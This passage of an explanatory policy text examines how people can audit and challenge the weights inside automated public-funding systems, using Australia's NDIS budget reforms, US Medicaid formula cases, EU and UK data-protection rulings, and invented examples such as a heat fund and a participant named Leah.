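No departure rate is right for every system, so it is more useful to compare the rate with the error rate from the random checks. If those checks find that 8% of recommendations are wrong and officials change only 0.5%, the officials are catching at most one error in 16. If they change 6%, they might be catching most of the errors, or they might be changing good recommendations and leaving the bad ones. The auditor has to read a sample to find out which.

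The limits below are rough, and an agency should adjust them to its own programme before launch.

| Pattern in the log | Possible cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Officials change less than a quarter as many recommendations as the random checks find to be wrong | Officials approve the advice without examining it | Slip some known errors into the queue, and reverse any that get through before they affect anyone |
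| Officials change more than 20% | The system is poor, or officials disagree with its weights | Compare it with a simple formula |
| Nearly all changes go one way, such as from approval to refusal | Officials fear blame for one kind of mistake | Look for penalties and targets that ignore the other kind |
| Officials change advice about one group at least twice as often as about another | They are correcting a bias in the system or adding their own | Estimate the weights with and without their changes |
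| The rate halves within a few months | The system has improved, or officials have stopped checking | Repeat the random checks |

The invented heat fund would easily pass the second of these limits, because its officials changed 5% of the recommendations. But those changes covered only 46 projects, too few to compare many groups with confidence, so a small fund may have to combine several years of records.

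Managers should not use these rates in staff appraisals. A clerk who has to disagree with the computer 5% of the time can meet the target by changing its recommendations for the people least likely to complain, who are often those who most need the money.

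## Appeals by individuals and challenges to the weights themselves

People who lose money because of a system's advice may complain that the agency has the facts about them wrong, that it misapplied its own rule, or that the rule weighs people like them unfairly. Most appeal bodies can deal with wrong facts and misapplied rules, but few can address the weights.

| Complaint | What would have to change | Who can usually change it |
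|---|---|---|
| The facts about me are wrong | One record | The agency, or a tribunal that reconsiders the case |
| The agency misapplied the rule to me | One calculation | The agency, a tribunal or a court |
| The rule weighs people like me unfairly | The formula, for everyone | The minister or legislature, or a court if the formula breaks a higher law |

An ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, can often look into all three but can usually only recommend a remedy. A tribunal could correct wrong facts in 1,000 appeals without changing an unfair formula.

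### How Australia will set disability budgets

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). At present, staff at the agency that runs it, the NDIA, build each budget from individual supports that they judge "reasonable and necessary". From April 2027 the agency will start moving adults to a different process, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026) describes in four steps:

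1. A trained assessor interviews the participant and records how much help they need, and how often, in 12 areas of life, such as self-care, communication and mental health. A questionnaire covers living arrangements and help from family. Some people also need one or more of 23 specialised assessments.
2. Rules translate these answers into the types of support the person needs.
3. A "budget method", also set in rules, turns the supports into money. It uses quotes for complex home modifications, fixed amounts for behaviour support, and estimated hours multiplied by an hourly cost for help with daily activities.
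4. An NDIA official reviews the budget and approves the plan.

Welfare weights can affect funding when the rules convert needs into hours of support. Suppose the rules allow 15 hours a week for someone who needs daily help with self-care, and 10 hours for someone who needs daily help with their mental health. At $70 an hour, that comes to $54,600 and $36,400 a year. Leah, an invented participant with a psychiatric disability, should get the lower amount under these rules. Three things could go wrong for her.

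| Problem | Leah's loss per year | Can the tribunal fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor meets her on a good day and records weekly help, worth 4 hours | $21,840 | Yes, through a new assessment |
| The agency uses an old price of $60 an hour | $5,200 | Yes, by applying the rule correctly |
| The method allows her 5 hours fewer than someone with an equal need for self-care | $18,200 | No |

### What the tribunal can and can't change

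The government says people keep their right to a review. Under the department's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026), a participant can still ask the NDIA for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. Both can consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the official applied the budget method correctly. The tribunal takes the official's place, with the same powers and rules. An appeal carries some risk, because either body can arrange a replacement assessment, which may raise the assessed needs, lower them or leave them unchanged.

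Critics described the change very differently after a leak in December 2025. Lyons (2025), in *‘Nightmare scenario for disabled people’*, reported that NDIA staff were told at an internal briefing that a computer program would generate plans and that they would have no discretion to amend them. According to The Guardian, an NDIA manager said the agency had legal advice that the tribunal could send a plan back for reassessment but could not have an outside party amend it.

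Executives then confirmed to a Senate committee that most participants would lose the ability to appeal their total funding to any outside body (Lyons, 2025, *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts*). When Senator Anne Ruston asked how this could happen without new legislation, a health official, Robyn Shannon, confirmed that Parliament had already passed that legislation the previous year (CathNews).

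These accounts are largely compatible. Leah may well get a bigger budget from the tribunal if the assessor got her needs wrong. But the NDIA's *a new way of planning* explains that a budget must follow from the assessment by the method in the rules, and the tribunal has to apply those rules too, so it has no power to decide that 10 hours is too few. The January fact sheet describes a somewhat more powerful tribunal than the leaked briefing does, one that can act in the official's place and not merely return the plan. Even so, the Justice and Equity Centre's *NDIS Insights 2025-26* identifies a replacement assessment as the main way to challenge a budget.

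The government also rejects the charge of "robo-planning". The department (2026) stresses in its talking points that the needs assessment is "not an automated process" but a conversation with a trained assessor, and the NDIA promises that real people will always approve plans. Both statements can be true even if a formula sets the amount. If officials can check that amount but not change it, their approval only confirms the calculation.

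There is a good case for a fixed method, which could give someone who can't afford a lawyer the same hours as someone who can. The Justice and Equity Centre points out that under the current process, people with more resources can produce better evidence and get better budgets. The tribunal that hears appeals also received 7,935 NDIS applications in 2024–25, 95% more than the year before, and about a fifth of cases took over 12 months. But a fixed method would repeat any mistake in the weights for everyone, so somebody outside the agency needs the power to examine them.

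### The August law and the October cuts

Parliament passed another NDIS law on 19 August 2026. According to the NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026), a participant who wants a new plan early must now show a significant and ongoing change in their needs or circumstances, and the agency has 90 days to decide whether to reassess. The evidence should usually be less than four months old (abilityNEWS). Leah can't use this route either, because an unfair weight is not a change in her needs or circumstances.

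The bill also let the minister cut funding for a whole group of supports by a percentage. The cuts began on 1 October and were 50% for social and community participation and 10% for building daily living skills, according to abilityNEWS, which cites the department's guide. The NDIA tells participants in *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026), "This change isn’t a reviewable decision."

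A uniform percentage cut can still fall much harder on some groups. According to the Parliamentary Library, the department expected in its impact analysis that people with psychosocial disability (disability arising from a mental health condition) would lose most. The Grattan Institute, a think tank, estimated an average loss of about $40,000 a year for people in supported accommodation, who have some of the highest needs in the scheme. It also identified what amounts to an implicit weight, arguing that the policy would "implicitly prioritise physical functioning" over taking part in community life.

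Some supports in the two categories are exempt from the cuts, including employment, high intensity and disability-related health supports. Separately, people who receive 24-hour support can ask for a variation if their combined budgets for daily life, housing and participation total at least $215,030, but someone with the same needs and a combined budget of $214,000 can't.

Participants had some protection against such cuts from *McGarrigle* (2017), in which the Federal Court confirmed that the scheme must fully fund reasonable and necessary supports. The new bill made the cuts apply even where they leave a person with less than that. A legislature can therefore undo a court victory over a formula by changing the law on which it rested.

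The October cuts apply to existing plans, not new ones, but the department and the NDIA told senators that the new budget rules would "build in similar financial disciplines". The budget method itself could then give less weight to community participation, and the tribunal would have to apply that lower weight.

### What the public has been able to comment on

The department's first consultation on the new rules, in early 2026, drew 1,518 responses. The department's *NDIS Rules* (2026) acknowledges that the consultation did not include the documents describing the needs assessment and the budget method. Many respondents asked how scores would determine funding. The government postponed the start to April 2027 and promised to share more information.

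A second consultation ran from 19 August to 14 October. The department named the 18 categories of support and described its general approach to funding each, but held back the calculations until later in 2026, when it would have done more testing. It asked the public what information would help participants understand how the agency calculates a budget. Respondents could not say whether 10 hours was fair, because the department had not published any hours.

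The department has promised to release drafts of all eight rules and hold another consultation before the end of 2026. That consultation will be the best chance to challenge the weights before the first new plans in April. According to abilityNEWS, the agency plans more than 10,000 test assessments. If the agency published the average budget for each type of disability at the same level of assessed need, groups could spot a gap like Leah's before the rules take effect.

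After that, the budget method may be difficult to change. The department's *Table of new framework planning rules* (2026) lists it as a "Category A/Transitional" rule, and a category A rule requires the agreement of every state and territory. This requirement protects participants from a minister who wants to cut budgets quickly, but it also means that people in Leah's position may have to persuade nine governments to correct a weight. The Federal Court could strike down a rule that exceeds the minister's powers, but it would not write a fairer replacement.

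### American courts that examined the formula

Courts in Idaho and Arkansas went further than Australia's tribunal will be able to. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho in 2012 after the state cut many of their budgets for care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state called its budget formula a trade secret until the court ordered it to disclose the details.

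The plaintiffs' experts could then check how the state had built the formula. The state had discarded about two thirds of its records because they were incomplete or made no sense, and its own tests had found differences between regions that it couldn't explain. In 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated the constitutional right to due process. In a settlement the following year, Idaho agreed to develop a new method with input from participants and to protect their budgets in the meantime.

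In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set patients' weekly hours of home care, which nurses had previously decided. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Colin Lecher's 2018 article for The Verge describes an assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. An ordinary appeal can fix a mistake like that. But litigation over the algorithm exposed errors in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes, which a patient would have been very unlikely to find alone.

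In the *Ledgerwood* case, a state judge struck down the Arkansas rule in 2018 because the agency had invited public comments without properly disclosing that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion. The state introduced a different assessment system the next year.

Neither judge decided how much one person's need should count against another's. Idaho lost because its formula was unreliable, and Arkansas lost because it skipped a step when adopting its formula. A state with good data and a proper comment period could give Leah five fewer hours and still comply with both rulings. American courts can review the weights more directly when an agency uses a protected trait or a viewpoint as its criterion, as in the humanities grants case.

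These cases also needed both lawyers and statisticians, and they were slow. Idaho's took five years from lawsuit to settlement. The cases may have helped other claimants most through disclosure, since an expert who has the formula can test it for everyone at once. Australians can't use the Idaho argument directly, because their constitution has no due process clause.

### European and British rights

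European law focuses on individual decisions, but under the *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21) a score can count as one if others draw strongly on it. A lender had refused a loan to someone in Germany after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument because it could leave the applicant without an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't owe one if only the lender had made a decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

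An agency therefore can't escape the rule by having an official sign whatever the software recommends. If Australia's budget method operated in Europe, a court would probably focus on whether the official could change the amount once the method had set it, rather than on the assessor's conversation.

Where the rule applies, a public body normally needs a law that authorises the automated decision and protects the person's interests. The safeguards the court mentioned include human intervention, a chance to contest the decision, appropriate statistical methods and measures to prevent discrimination. The last two concern the model, so they could support a complaint about its weights. Only someone who was the subject of a decision can bring that complaint, and it fails if the official seriously considered the whole file.

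Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets someone significantly affected by a decision ask the public body to explain what role a high-risk AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right to an explanation in C-203/22 covers only automated decisions, but Article 86 also covers those in which people play a real part, so it adds most where an official has the final say. It depends on the same list of high-risk uses as Article 27, so it may be hard to use before that list's main duties start in December 2027. It also leaves out fixed formulas and gives no power to change the result.

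The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of the rule, allowing organisations to make significant decisions in more situations without meaningful human involvement. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond, and give them a way to contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so most fully automated disability awards would still face them. But a human reviewer who has to apply the same rules can only correct Leah's hourly price, not give her the extra five hours.

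British courts can occasionally rule on the formula itself. In *Johnson* (2020), four working mothers challenged the calculation of Universal Credit. When their payday fell close to the end of a monthly assessment period, the system sometimes counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next, which made their payments fluctuate sharply. The Court of Appeal held that the government's refusal to fix this was irrational. But irrationality is hard to prove, and a weight can be unfair without meeting that test.

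### When nobody receives a decision

Leah can appeal her plan, but when a ministry divides a climate fund between regions, the people who lose may never receive a letter. In the invented heat fund, the tool counted a hot night in a rural home 0.80 times as much as one in a similar urban home, and the village of Mill Lane just missed a grant. Its residents have no personal record to correct, so they can only challenge the weight as a group.

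**Public comment** is the cheapest route for an agency, but it only works if people can see the numbers. In England, NICE, the body that recommends which treatments the health service should fund, restricted a dementia drug on the basis of an economic model and gave the manufacturer, Eisai, only a version that it couldn't fully run. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2008 that fairness required NICE to hand over a working copy. A lower court had found that the guidance relied too heavily on a test score that could misjudge people with learning disabilities or limited English. Both rulings would help Mill Lane, although winning them required a drug company's budget.

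In the United States, federal law exempts rules about grants and benefits from the usual duty to invite public comments. The Department of Health and Human Services had voluntarily invited comments on these rules since 1971, but ended that policy in 2025. Even where agencies invite comments, they can ignore popular ones. Australia's cuts went ahead in October despite widespread calls to change the bill. The Senate committee that examined it received over 4,000 submissions in about a month, and almost all the witnesses at its hearings wanted changes, according to Michael West Media's *NDIS reforms on rocky ground at end of snap inquiry*.

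**Lawsuits by groups** can force an answer if a court agrees to hear them. American courts usually require a concrete injury to the plaintiff. In a 1993 case about Jacksonville's contracts, the Supreme Court made this easier to show for people who compete for public money. An association of contractors had to prove only that the rules stopped its members from competing on equal terms, not that they would have won a contract. By that reasoning, Mill Lane's housing association could challenge a rule that put it at an unlawful disadvantage, but a tenant whose landlord never applied would have a harder time.

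The European Court of Human Rights took a similar step on climate policy in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024). It let an association of older Swiss women bring a claim that it would not hear from four individual members, and found that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. But it left the choice of measures to the government, so the ruling doesn't determine whose home gets shutters first. The women had started their campaign in the Swiss courts and government offices in 2016, eight years before the ruling. A fund would have spent its money by then, and if a court froze the fund until it ruled, everyone's home would stay hot while they waited.

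**An ombudsman** costs the complainant nothing and can look for patterns across thousands of cases. For example, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman warned senators that a proposed rule on medical treatment could discriminate against people who couldn't afford it or lived too far away. But an ombudsman depends on the agency's cooperation and usually can't order a change. In 2017 the same office examined Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that calculated welfare debts from averaged income data, and recommended improvements, but the government kept using the method until late 2019.

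**A vote in the legislature** gives weights the clearest authority. The October cuts are a partial model, because either house of Australia's Parliament can disallow the minister's percentage but can't change it, for example from 50% to 30%. It would be better to put the heat fund's weights in a short schedule that legislators can amend, with a table showing who gains and loses at each value. Legislators would then see the 0.80 for rural homes and have to adopt it or tell the agency to remove it.

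The main drawback of legislative votes is delay, so legislators should vote on the weights and leave technical corrections to the agency. The main limit is that a majority can vote for weights that favour itself. If 80% of the fund's voters live in towns, legislators may openly choose weights that disadvantage Mill Lane, which previously happened by accident. Discrimination law still has to protect groups that can't win votes.

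**A citizens' panel** can consider a minority's case more fully, because its members have time to listen to evidence. In 2008 the Citizens Council, NICE's panel of members of the public, advised it to consider the severity of an illness when comparing treatments. NICE introduced general weights for severity 14 years later, in 2022, and these count health gains 1.2 or 1.7 times as much for people with the most severe conditions. Despite the delay, this shows that ordinary people can help with the kind of question the heat fund raises.

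Panels can be expensive. France's climate convention of 150 citizens cost more than €5 million, and the government and parliament dropped or weakened many of its proposals. A panel on one fund's weights could be much smaller. Paying 40 people $200 a day for six days would cost $48,000. Even if staff, experts and travel brought the total to $400,000, the panel would cost 1% of what the $40 million heat fund spends in a year.

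Random selection can leave out the people most affected. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random panel of 40 has a 45% chance of including none of its members. Organisers can reserve places for affected groups, but should say so, because the panel's vote then no longer estimates what the whole public wants.

None of these routes guarantees that anyone will rerun the system with the weights a group proposes, but an agency could offer to do so itself. If an organisation representing an affected group submits evidence that a weight is unfair, the agency would rerun the last funding round with a corrected weight and publish which projects change places. The minister would have, say, 60 days to accept or reject the correction and give reasons. For Mill Lane, the agency would raise the rural weight from 0.80 to 1 and publish the new list. The rerun would cost little because the agency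 already has the software and the applications. To keep the number of requests manageable, the agency could limit each organisation to one per funding round. It could also let small groups use the auditor's evidence so that they don't have to pay for their own.
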